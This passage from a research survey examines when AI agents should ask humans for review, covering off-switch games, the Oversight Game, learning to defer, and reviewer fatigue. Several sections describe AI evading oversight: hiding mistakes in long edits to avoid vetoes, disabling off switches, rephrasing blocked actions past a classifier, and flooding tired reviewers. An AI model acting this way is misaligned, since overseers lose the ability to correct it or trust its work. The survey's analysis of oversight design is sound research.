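Cai and colleagues argue that a gate should call for help less often as the robot improves. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism starts with one or two runs in which an expert watches and steps in. It then learns a score for each action in each situation. Training pushes the score toward −1 for the expert's action, and toward +1 for the robot's action wherever the two clearly differ. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can call before it makes a mistake. The robot calls when the score for its action is above a cut-off, which the system keeps at a level that only 5% of scores exceed.

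In a driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of expert involvement. The car trained with this mechanism then completed 82% of new drives on its own, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the part that passes scores back, the figure was 57%. This is good evidence that a gate for tasks of many steps should take later steps into account.

The evidence that the mechanism reduces calls is mixed. In a simple game of navigating four rooms, the expert controlled 9% of the steps, compared with 27% under ThriftyDAgger. In the driving simulator, however, the figures were 24% and 21%, so the improvement there came from better-timed help. The moving cut-off may be part of the reason, because if all scores fall together as the robot improves, the cut-off falls with them and the robot keeps calling.

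The "expert" in these experiments was also a neural network. In the initial runs, it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, the same rule Cai and colleagues use to label actions for the score. The experiments therefore don't show whether the mechanism can learn a real person's judgement about when to step in. That judgement may depend on the stakes or on what the person expects to happen next.

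### Learning the long-term value of a call

Xue and colleagues come closest to treating "ask" as an action in its own right. Their method, AGSA, trains a gate with two actions, letting the robot continue and calling a person. After a call, the person takes over for a few steps and judges whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of control went better than their previous one. The system uses the comparisons between stretches to train a model that scores behavior.

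The gate's reward combines the person's verdict on the call with these scores. The gate learns from this reward the long-term value of calling and of not calling in each situation, and calls when calling has the higher value. The reward contains no fixed penalty *c* for asking, so only the person's verdicts discourage needless calls.

The robot receives a reward of −1 for the action just before a call and 0 for its other actions. It therefore learns to avoid situations that lead to calls, without copying a person who may drive badly. The same reward would be risky with a coding agent, which might learn to get harmful actions past the gate, as the Road Runner program did.

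In simulations of moving robots, Xue and colleagues replaced the learned gate with a disagreement gate and left the rest of the system unchanged. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the average score fell from 94 to 81 for a hopping robot, from 118 to 18 for a walking one and from 87 to 22 for a running one. This is the most direct evidence that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to call a human. However, software simulated the human judgements by comparing the simulator's true rewards, so the feedback was more reliable than a tired person's would be.

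Xue and colleagues also tested AGSA with real students who were new to a driving simulator, and added random delays to the controls. AGSA involved the person in 40% of the 20,000 training steps, compared with 87% for a disagreement gate. The trained car then completed 40% of drives on new roads. The disagreement gate's car completed none, and the best result from methods with constant human monitoring was 19%. Training was only slightly safer than with the disagreement gate, with a total safety cost of 51 instead of 55. (The safety cost reflects collisions and departures from the road.)

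The students rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with at least 4.5 for the two methods that required constant monitoring. They also reported less anxiety with AGSA, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the students not being directly responsible for safety violations. Reducing anxiety this way isn't clearly an advantage in a veto gate, where the reviewer is responsible for preventing violations.

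### Guarantees when mistakes are permanent

An agent that works on the only copy of a customer database can't safely learn by trial and error, as a robot can in a driving simulator, where crashes do no harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that must avoid permanent mistakes while they are still learning in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Asking is a special action in their model that shows the agent what a mentor (a human supervisor) would do in the current situation. They evaluate the agent by comparing its chance of completing all its steps without a catastrophe with the mentor's.

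Their first result is negative. If the agent asks at a shrinking share of steps as its task gets longer, in the worst case a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one region gives no information about the next. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the risks accumulate. With a 0.1% risk at every step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000.

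The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples, and that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call the second assumption local generalization. If two situations are a distance *d* apart, replacing the mentor's action in one with the mentor's action from the other can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *Kd*, where *K* is a constant.

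Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe an algorithm that uses these assumptions. The agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. It acts on that prediction if it has already asked in a similar enough situation and the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

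As the task gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps at which it asks both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues also prove a version for agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The gap between the mentor's average reward per step and the agent's approaches zero, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent can never restart.

The guarantee may be useful only for extremely long tasks. Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, the upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million steps, the limit is about 3% when *n* is 1 and 53% when *n* is 10. When *n* is 10, lowering the limit to 10% would take 10²² steps. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent may ask far less often, but the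 theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The theorem also assumes a much better human than most veto gates have. Its mentor always answers, never changes policy, and demonstrates an action instead of judging a proposal. The agent becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor makes serious mistakes. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

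Local generalization is probably the hardest assumption to meet in software. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but a command that deletes one folder may differ by only a few characters from one that erases the disk. The agent needs a measure of distance that puts those two commands far apart. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent doesn't need a full description of every situation, only the distance to its nearest relevant question. They call even this "far from trivial".

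The algorithm asks when a situation is unfamiliar, the criterion that worked badly for robots. But here only the mentor's answers make a situation familiar, even if the agent has passed through it fifty times without asking. The theory also assumes a limit, *K*, on how sharply the risk can change between similar situations. When a fork is close to someone's mouth, a tiny difference in position can change the risk substantially, so *K* is large and the guarantee is weak. For irreversible actions, a gate should therefore count how often a reviewer has examined something very similar, not how often the agent has done it without incident.

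## When the reviewer chooses whether to look

A gate that counts how often a reviewer has examined something similar must detect whether the reviewer really examined it. A developer who gets an ask can read it closely or approve it unread, and that choice depends partly on how useful earlier asks were. The value of an ask also depends on whether anyone will read it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect each other, offers several models of this problem, the earliest of which assumes that the human always looks.

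### Why an uncertain system gains from a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose only goal is to benefit a human but which isn't sure whether an action would do so. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off.

Suppose the action has a 99% chance of being worth $20 and a 1% chance of doing $500 of damage. Acting at once is worth $14.80 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the human can tell which case it is, waiting is worth $19.80 on average, because the human stops the action only when it would do damage. The robot gains $5 by waiting instead of acting at once, which equals the expected harm *hL* from the cost formula.

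Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, but it gains nothing if the robot is certain of the action's value. The human's choice must also depend on whether the action is good. If the switch were operated at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

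The result gives a system a reason to accept a veto even if nobody has trained it to obey. But it assumes that answers are free. If each one cost $6, the robot in the example would do better to act without waiting.

### How human error shrinks the gain

A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that the gain from waiting depends on the human's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty.

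In the $20 example, a human who stops 80% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones reduces the gain from waiting to about $3, down from $5. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions. If the human does no better than that, waiting loses about 31 cents, and a robot that cared only about the human's benefit would bypass the human.

When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting is

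*σ*² × (average slope) − |*μ*| × P(override)

The slope is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises with each extra unit of value. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human tells good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

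In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and extra uncertainty does more damage when it has more actions to choose from. A builder who makes a system as unsure as possible, so that it accepts correction, will therefore have a system that gets little done. Since an overconfident system is hard to correct, calibration affects whether a system benefits from a veto at all, as well as where its threshold should be.

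### Play or ask, trust or oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer to an already trained agent. For each action the agent proposes, the layer chooses either to play, which runs the action, or to ask. At the same time, without seeing the layer's choice, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer plays | The action runs | The action runs |
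| Layer asks | The action runs | The human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can't intervene unless the layer asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent highly autonomous systems where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible. The rule makes safety depend on whether the layer asks.

Both players receive the same reward, which consists of three penalties:

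−*λ* × [an unsafe action runs] − *c*ₐ × [the layer asks] − *c*ₒ × [the human oversees]

Each bracket is 1 if the event in it happens and 0 otherwise. In one of their experiments, *λ* is 50 and the other two penalties are each 0.1. If the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, the rewards for that step are as follows.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer plays | −50 | −50.1 |
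| Layer asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best result comes when the layer asks and the reviewer oversees. But it is also stable for the layer to play and the reviewer to trust, because neither can improve the result by changing alone. Asking only makes the result worse if the reviewer never looks, and looking is wasted effort if the layer never asks.

At these penalties, the layer should ask once the human looks more than 0.2% of the time, so the bad pattern is easy to escape. It is harder to escape when the penalty for asking is larger. If that penalty is 3 and the expected harm is 32, the layer should ask only if the human looks more than 9% of the time. A developer who approves nearly every prompt unread may look less often than that.

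### When more autonomy cannot hurt the human

Overman and Bayati's local alignment theorem concerns a layer that stops asking in one situation while everything else stays the same. Under two assumptions, this change makes the human worse off only if it also makes the layer worse off.

The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, each player's expected total reward *V* splits into a shared part Φ and a private part *U* that depends only on the other player's behavior:

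*V*(layer) = Φ + *U*(layer)

*V*(human) = Φ + *U*(human)

The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's private part doesn't fall when the layer switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

To prove this, suppose the switch raises the layer's total by 3. The layer's private part depends only on the human's behavior, which hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The human's total includes the same Φ, and the human's private part hasn't fallen, so the human gains at least 3.

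When both players receive the same reward, their totals are identical, so the theorem is almost a tautology. It is more useful as a specification for builders, who can let the layer ask less often if they make the assumptions true and each reduction raises the layer's own expected reward.

The theorem compares asking with not asking for a given reviewer. If the reviewer has stopped looking, asking is wasted effort. Not asking may then hurt nobody, but the reviewer could still be much better off if they started looking again.

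The ask-burden assumption can also fail. A developer may learn how the agent works from its asks, and a bank may need to show a regulator that a person approved each payment. Overman and Bayati prove that the assumption holds under a protocol close to a pure veto, where the human's only correction is to shut the system down. But their proof requires the human to value each proposed action at least as much as the agent does. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that earns reward from an action that harms the human, and preventing such actions is the main reason to have a veto.

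A second theorem covers the shared reward. Among pairs of policies that never run an unsafe action, the pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable, meaning that neither player can lower the cost alone without making the system unsafe. Learning may not find that pair, however. If each player improves its own policy separately, the theory guarantees only that they reach an approximately stable pair, which may be playing and trusting.

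### Lava and party guests

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal quickly on a 10-by-12 grid, then put lava in three places along its route. The agent's policy stayed fixed while the layer learned when to ask and a simulated human learned when to oversee. If the layer asked while the human was overseeing, the system replaced the agent's move with a random safe one, so the human had to recognize danger but didn't need to know the route to the goal.

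The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The layer and the overseer each began by intervening about half the time and settled at 28.2%.

In a variation, the layer was penalized 0.05 for each ask and the overseer 0.5 for each look. Violations still ended at zero, but the layer asked at about 40% of steps while the overseer looked at about 32%, so at least a fifth of the asks reached someone who wasn't looking. Another theorem limits how much the human can lose when the two rewards differ, but the limit is very loose here. With the discount factor of 0.99 used to train the agent, the limit is 200, equal to the penalty for four violations.

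The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user throwing a party asks the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. The assistant could let in the wrong people. Because the user mentioned no end time, it could also give guests access that never expires.

Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a map of about ten steps, usually with two risky ones, and assigned each risky step a probability and a penalty. Each ask and each look lowered the score by 3. In the party scenario, asking and looking only at the two risky steps scores about +21 on average, compared with −18 for asking and looking at every step and −32 for never doing either.

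Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a Qwen3 language model with 30 billion parameters, one to decide when to ask and one to play the human. They used 114 scenarios for training and held out 30 for testing. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated human oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The two copies each learned this from the shared reward alone, without exchanging messages. However, when training began, both already chose to ask or oversee at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so training mostly removed unnecessary asks. The high starting rates probably helped the pair avoid the trap of playing and trusting.

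These figures are evidence that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that a person would coordinate with a model. No human took part, and people, unlike language models, get tired and put off answering prompts. Both players also started from the same model and read the same description of each step, so they were likely to agree about what looked risky.

The task was also easier than the one a real gate faces. Someone had identified the risky steps in advance, and the descriptions of those steps often pointed to the problem. For example, the description of the step that sets the guests' access notes that the user gave no end time. The instructions told the AI to ask when a task was ambiguous, and if the AI asked and the human looked, the violation was always prevented. A real agent has to notice the missing end time itself. If it doesn't, the human can't step in under the game's rules.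 A veto gate outside the agent can hold an action back whether or not the agent notices a problem.

### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly rational human shouldn't always get the final say if the AI has information the human lacks. In its example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which of the two versions the deletion code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

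| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Asking carries no penalty in this game, and the user makes no errors of judgement, but the AI's request doesn't show which code the user is approving. If it did, the user could choose correctly every time and the average would be 2.

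Garber and colleagues prove that the best policy may ask less often after the human learns more, although the average result never gets worse. So if an agent asks less often after a team improves its prompts, that doesn't necessarily mean it has become less cooperative.

### The robot that doesn't ask

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines hidden information with a human who chooses whether to look. For example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp will probably topple the stack. The floor operator can't see the bracket.

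A grasp from a damaged shelf is worth −840 on average, and one from a sound shelf +430. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so the expected value from her point of view is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

She would therefore let the grasp go ahead. If she treats being asked as routine, it doesn't change her mind, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot then does better by not asking, and it carries out a grasp that its own sensors show is dangerous.

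Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. When it asks, the operator learns that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents. In Tong's example, she is equally likely to want a dangerous grasp stopped or allowed to go ahead. When there is danger, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100, or 320. Danger occurs 30% of the time, so the expected gain over never asking is 96 per proposal.

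Without that understanding, the operator steps in only if she thinks the chance of danger is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. With it, her initial estimate no longer matters, because she can infer from the robot's request that the grasp is dangerous. The robot should ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grasp is above 100/840, or about 12%.

False alarms weaken the warning, and they do so fastest when danger is rare. At a 30% chance of danger, the robot could ask about 84% of safe grasps as well and the operator would still be right to stop the grasp after an ask. At a 1% chance, she should ignore the asks once the robot raises them for more than about 2% of safe grasps. (These limits follow from Tong's payoffs and assume that the operator can't inspect the shelf.)

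A veto gate with a low risk threshold can ask for review even when a mistake is unlikely. At the 0.4% threshold in the package example, the chance of a mistake may be only one in 250 when the gate asks. Asking is still worthwhile if the developer can read the command and find the mistake, but a reviewer who can't judge the command has almost no reason to stop it. A gate should therefore show its risk estimate and its reason for asking, and distinguish a routine check from a warning that it has found something wrong.

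Tong suggests that the same situation arises when a chief executive without technical training supervises a coding agent. The agent finds that its planned change to the login system will cause intermittent failures, but the executive expects the change to be an improvement. Tong tested neither case, so the argument is purely mathematical.

### How an ask comes to count as a warning

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents. If the robot keeps taking items from the damaged shelf, she sees the results and raises her estimate of the danger. Once her estimate passes 34%, she looks when the robot asks, even if she doesn't treat the request as evidence. In Tong's example, one dangerous grasp is enough to raise her estimate past 34%, but that grasp costs 840 on average.

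Less obvious dangers take much longer. The average number of rounds is roughly

(distance to the threshold) / (average information per outcome)

with the distance measured in log-odds. Suppose the operator starts with a 1% estimate, and accidents happen on 10% of grasps from a damaged shelf and 5% of those from a sound one. Tong's limits then put the average at between 190 and 224 grasps, all from a damaged shelf.

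The robot can shorten this by asking whenever, and only when, it detects danger, even if the operator ignores the first ask. That ask lowers the reward by 100 and prevents nothing. But a robot with a sound shelf would never have asked, so she now knows that the shelf is damaged, and from the next round she stops the grasp. If rewards lose 10% of their value each round, this policy does better than never asking, as long as there is more than a 13% chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grasp. Tong hasn't worked out the best combination of asking and learning from accidents.

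This assumes that the operator knows the robot's rule for asking. It also assumes that the danger is permanent, whereas an agent's next action may be harmless even if its last one wasn't. In practice, reviewers would have to learn from past asks how often an ask signals real danger. If someone inspects the shelf after each of twenty asks and finds damage fifteen times, the operator has good reason to take the next ask seriously. If they find damage only once, she will probably stop looking, and she may then miss an ask that does signal danger. A team can speed up this learning by telling reviewers what triggers an ask and what earlier asks uncovered.

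### Fewer vetoes without fewer mistakes

Tong's robot skips asks that would do no good, but it has the same goals as the operator. A system whose builder rewards it for getting few vetoes has a reason to avoid useful reviews as well. Suppose a coding agent makes mistakes in 10% of its changes, and the developer catches 80% of those and refuses 5% of sound changes. The agent could halve its mistakes, or it could make the same mistakes but bury them in long edits where the developer catches only 20%. (The figures are invented.)

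| | Changes vetoed | Wrong changes that run |
|---|---|---|
| No change in behavior | 12.5% | 2% |
| Half as many mistakes | 8.75% | 1% |
| Same mistakes, harder to see | 6.5% | 8% |

A reward for fewer vetoes favors the last row, which has four times as much harm as the first.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can learn to avoid interventions. It can change its surroundings, for example by disabling an off switch or moving to where a supervisor can't see it. It can also change its proposals so that they don't trigger an intervention. Long edits are an example of the second.

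They also show that the incentive depends on the learning method. Evolution strategies, which test whole policies and favor those with the highest total reward, learn to avoid any intervention that lowers the total. Q-learning learns the value of each action from what happens after that action is executed, and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next. This calculation leaves out future interventions, so the agent eventually behaves as if nobody ever intervened.

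Developers often train language-model agents by rewarding whole attempts, which probably makes them more like the first group. Q-learning also loses its advantage if the builder subtracts reward for each veto, because the agent then learns to avoid vetoes.

### Ways to remove the incentive

The shared reward in the Oversight Game penalizes unsafe actions that are carried out, not vetoes, so a hidden mistake still lowers the agent's reward. But the penalty can be applied only if someone detects the mistake. If the edit fools both the developer and whoever scores the outcome, the agent gains by hiding the mistake.

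The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the cost of asking, especially when harm is rare. Overman and Bayati prove that the best joint policy is safe if

*λ* > (*c*ₐ + *c*ₒ) / ((1 − *γ*)*η*)

where *γ* is the discount factor and *η* is the smallest chance of a violation under any policy that isn't perfectly safe. With asks and looks at 0.1 each and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough only if every unsafe policy has at least a 40% chance of causing a violation. If one has a chance of only one in 1,000, the formula requires a penalty above 20,000. Smaller penalties may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

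Independent audits can catch harm that the agent never raised. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests random inspections to give the agent a constant incentive to behave as if its supervisor were present. It compares the problem to the diesel cars that changed their behavior when they detected an emissions test. The incentive is weak if audits are rare. If auditors check 2% of actions and recognize 80% of the harmful ones, they catch a harmful action 1.6% of the time. To deter the agent, the penalty then has to be more than 62 times what it gains from the action. Auditors also need to see different evidence from the first reviewer, because a second developer who reads the same long edit may miss the same mistake. If the agent can tell which actions will be audited, the audits give it no reason to behave well on the others.

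A builder can also train the gate separately and keep its vetoes out of the agent's reward. The gate then learns from outcomes and audits, while the agent gains nothing in training by getting past it. *Parenting* (2019) describes a related method in which a human supervisor guides a learning agent by choosing between short clips of its behavior. Actions the supervisor doesn't see produce no training signal, so the agent isn't rewarded for misbehaving out of sight. In a small grid test, the agent still followed the best policy in 96 of 100 trials after the supervisor left. In the other four, it ran into a wall, apparently because the grid looked different without the supervisor.

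Separation can waste the reviewer's time, because an agent that learns nothing from vetoes may keep proposing the same bad action. It also fails if the agent keeps training for task reward with the gate in place, since a blocked action earns nothing and one that gets past the gate may earn a lot. The Road Runner program found its classifier's blind spot this way.

An agent can adapt within a session even after its training is over. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent may next try something safer, or it may try the same action in a form that the classifier doesn't recognize. Notifying the user after repeated blocks limits these attempts, but a harmful action could still get through before the user is notified.

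## Limited attention and tired reviewers

Even a reviewer who means to read every ask has limited attention. Anthropic describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop attending closely to what they approve. Each ask uses some of the reviewer's attention, so later asks have a lower catch rate and are less valuable. The gate therefore can't use a fixed catch rate for a reviewer.

In the earlier example, where an ask costs $2 and a mistake costs $500, lowering the catch rate from 80% to 20% raised the threshold for asking from about 0.75% to 3.0%. The team can't choose between the two thresholds without knowing how many asks each one produces and how that many would affect the developer.

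### The price of one more ask

This example uses the invented sample of 1,000 actions, 40 of them wrong, with the costs and false veto rate from the cost example. One developer handles all the asks in a day. The developer's average catch rate for the day is 80% minus 1.5 percentage points for every ten asks, so it is 20% at 400 asks. The last column shows what would happen if the developer never tired.

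| Asks | Wrong actions among them | Catch rate | Mistakes stopped | Total cost | Total cost at a steady 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 | 12 | 77% | 9.2 | $15,400 | $15,200 |
| 80 | 27 | 68% | 18.4 | $11,000 | $9,400 |
| 150 | 33 | 57.5% | 19.0 | $10,900 | $7,200 |
| 400 | 39 | 20% | 7.8 | $17,300 | $5,600 |

Of the options in the table, asking 400 times is best if the developer never tires, but asking 150 times is best if the developer does. For a developer who tires, asking 400 times stops fewer mistakes than asking 20 times.

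The cost formula misses this because it charges each ask only for its own time. One more ask also makes the developer slightly worse at all the others. If each ask lowers the catch rate by *k*, and *W* wrong actions are among the asks, the full price of one more ask is

*c* + *kWL*

At 150 asks, *k* is 0.0015 and *W* is 33, so the second term is about $25 and each ask costs about $27 instead of $2. With that cost, the formula gives a threshold of 9.6%. The same calculation at 80 asks gives 6.8%. The best threshold for this developer is therefore between 7% and 10%, roughly ten times the original figure.

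A gate that keeps updating the old formula with the measured catch rate would still ask too often. The formula gives 3.0% at 400 asks, which makes the gate ask less, and 1.0% at 150 asks, which makes it ask more. The gate settles somewhere in between, where the total cost is higher than at 150 asks. To do better, it must also account for how the catch rate changes with the number of asks.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

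In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates this loop for a coding agent. Turan labeled 125 possible actions by hand: 42 as safe to run, 52 as needing approval and 31 as never safe to run. Many are deliberately hard to judge, such as installing a package or running a deletion command disguised by encoding. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate sent actions scoring above a threshold for review. The penalties were as follows.

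| Label | Run without asking | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should never run | 50 | 1 |

If the reviewer is perfect, these penalties favor asking about almost everything. The scores separated safe actions from dangerous ones so poorly that the gate could catch every dangerous action only by also asking about nearly every safe one.

Turan then made the reviewer fallible. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches its capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

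| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the gate always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human took part, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data. Turan acknowledges that the result that always asking is worse follows from this assumption. The shares of 64–72% also shouldn't guide a real gate. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, which may be why the safest share came out near two-thirds. An agent whose actions are nearly all harmless would need a much lower share.

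The simulation suggests showing reviewers the riskiest actions first. In the simulation, the catch rate depends only on how many reviews came before, so an unnecessary ask does harm only if a dangerous action comes after it. Once the reviewer has seen the riskiest actions, asking about the rest could only help. Not all of an agent's actions can wait, but a gate could delay audits and routine checks until the reviewer has handled the urgent asks.

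Turan also examined how far reviewers agree about what is risky by having three language models label all 125 actions. One was instructed to play a cautious reviewer, one a pragmatic reviewer and one a reviewer strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the reviewers were models, the kappa is only a rough stand-in for disagreement between people. If real reviewers disagree as much, an apparent fall in the catch rate on a later shift may partly reflect a different reviewer with looser standards.

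Fatigue is also a security concern, because anyone who can flood a reviewer with requests can make a harmful one more likely to get through.

### Deferring to a tired expert

A gate can base its decision partly on how much work the reviewer has already done. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) does this for deferral, where the human answers the case. Its system, FALCON, takes as input an image and the number of images the human has already handled in the session, then decides whether the human or the AI should classify the image.

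FALCON uses reinforcement learning to maximize the number of correct answers over a whole session while keeping the human's share of the work within set limits. During training, a penalty for using the human grows whenever that share exceeds the upper limit, and a second penalty grows whenever it falls below the lower limit. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the AI decides about 40% of cases.

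The simulated humans become more accurate at first, then tire. One might start at 80% accuracy, peak at 95% and end at 50%. The tests used everyday photographs, photographs labeled by emotion, slides of colon tissue and microscope images of bone, in sessions of 100 or 200 images. Averaged over all divisions of work between human and AI, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method on each dataset. On the everyday photographs, when every method was trained on the same fatigue pattern used to test it, the gain was 0.8 points for humans who barely tired, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue.

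At equal workload, FALCON can gain only by picking images the AI would get wrong, or by spreading the work more evenly between sessions. These gains probably don't come from saving hard cases for a fresh human, because a simulated human's accuracy depends only on how many images came before, not on the image. For a fixed number of human decisions in a session, the human's expected score is therefore the same whichever images they get.

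A veto gate has a better reason to consider timing, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a developer catches 80% of mistakes in the morning and 40% in the late afternoon. If a database conversion has an 8% chance of causing $50,000 in harm, reviewing it in the morning instead of the late afternoon prevents another $1,600 of expected harm. For a package install with a 6% chance of causing $500 in harm, the difference is $12. A gate could therefore hold the conversion until the next morning if nothing urgent depends on it.

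Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correctly recalling patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did better than the other methods. The humans in this test were simulated and the images were of colon tissue, so the test shows that FALCON can work with a realistic rate of decline, but not that it would help radiologists. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the human recovers only between sessions. A developer may need five seconds for one request and ten minutes for the next, so time spent reviewing would probably be a better measure of workload than the number of requests.

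### Sharing asks among several reviewers

A team with several reviewers can spread the work, but sending each case to the best person for it may overload that person. Suppose Ana correctly judges 95% of database changes and 90% of emails, while Ben manages 60% and 88%. Ana is better at both, but if each has time for only one case, Ana should take the database change and Ben the email, for an expected 1.83 correct answers. Swapping them would give 1.50.

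*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that automates this kind of assignment for fraud analysts. DeCCaF trains one model to predict how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. Training needs only one analyst's answer per past case, which is usually all a company has. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once while keeping each analyst within a case limit. Training gives more weight to expensive mistakes, so the method aims to minimize the total cost of errors instead of their number.

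The test data were synthetic bank account applications modeled on real ones, and 1.1% of them were fraudulent. An alert system flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them between an AI classifier and nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, wrongly rejecting a customer counted about one-eighteenth as much as accepting a fraudster. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in weighted errors over six combinations of error weights and alert rates.

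In these tests, each analyst and the classifier had to take a preset share of the cases, about a tenth. The saving therefore comes from matching cases to people and doesn't show how many cases should go to a human. The analysts also never got tired, so the last case of the day got the same attention as the first. A team could account for fatigue by setting each reviewer's limit at the point where their catch rate starts to fall.

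A veto gate usually has to decide whether to ask about each action as it arrives, without seeing the rest of the day's actions. If it can ask for 80 reviews a day and uses them all by noon, a dangerous action at four o'clock goes unreviewed. It can reduce this risk by basing its threshold for asking on past days and keeping some reviews in reserve. Reviewers may also be absent. Alves and colleagues object to training a classifier jointly with its human partners because the classifier would have to handle the cases it is worst at whenever those people were away.

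### How quickly attention falls

In Anthropic's test, the best available measurement with a coding agent, paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, they refused about 17% of those early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different sessions, and differences between testers or their tasks may explain some of the drop.

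The early catch rate is at least as worrying as the drop. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before fatigue could have had much effect. Asking them less often might have kept the rate at 17%, which is still very poor.

If the developer in the cost example performed like these testers, the system would have almost no reason to ask. At a catch rate of 20%, asking beats both running and blocking only in a narrow range of risks. That range is narrower at 17% and disappears at 5%.

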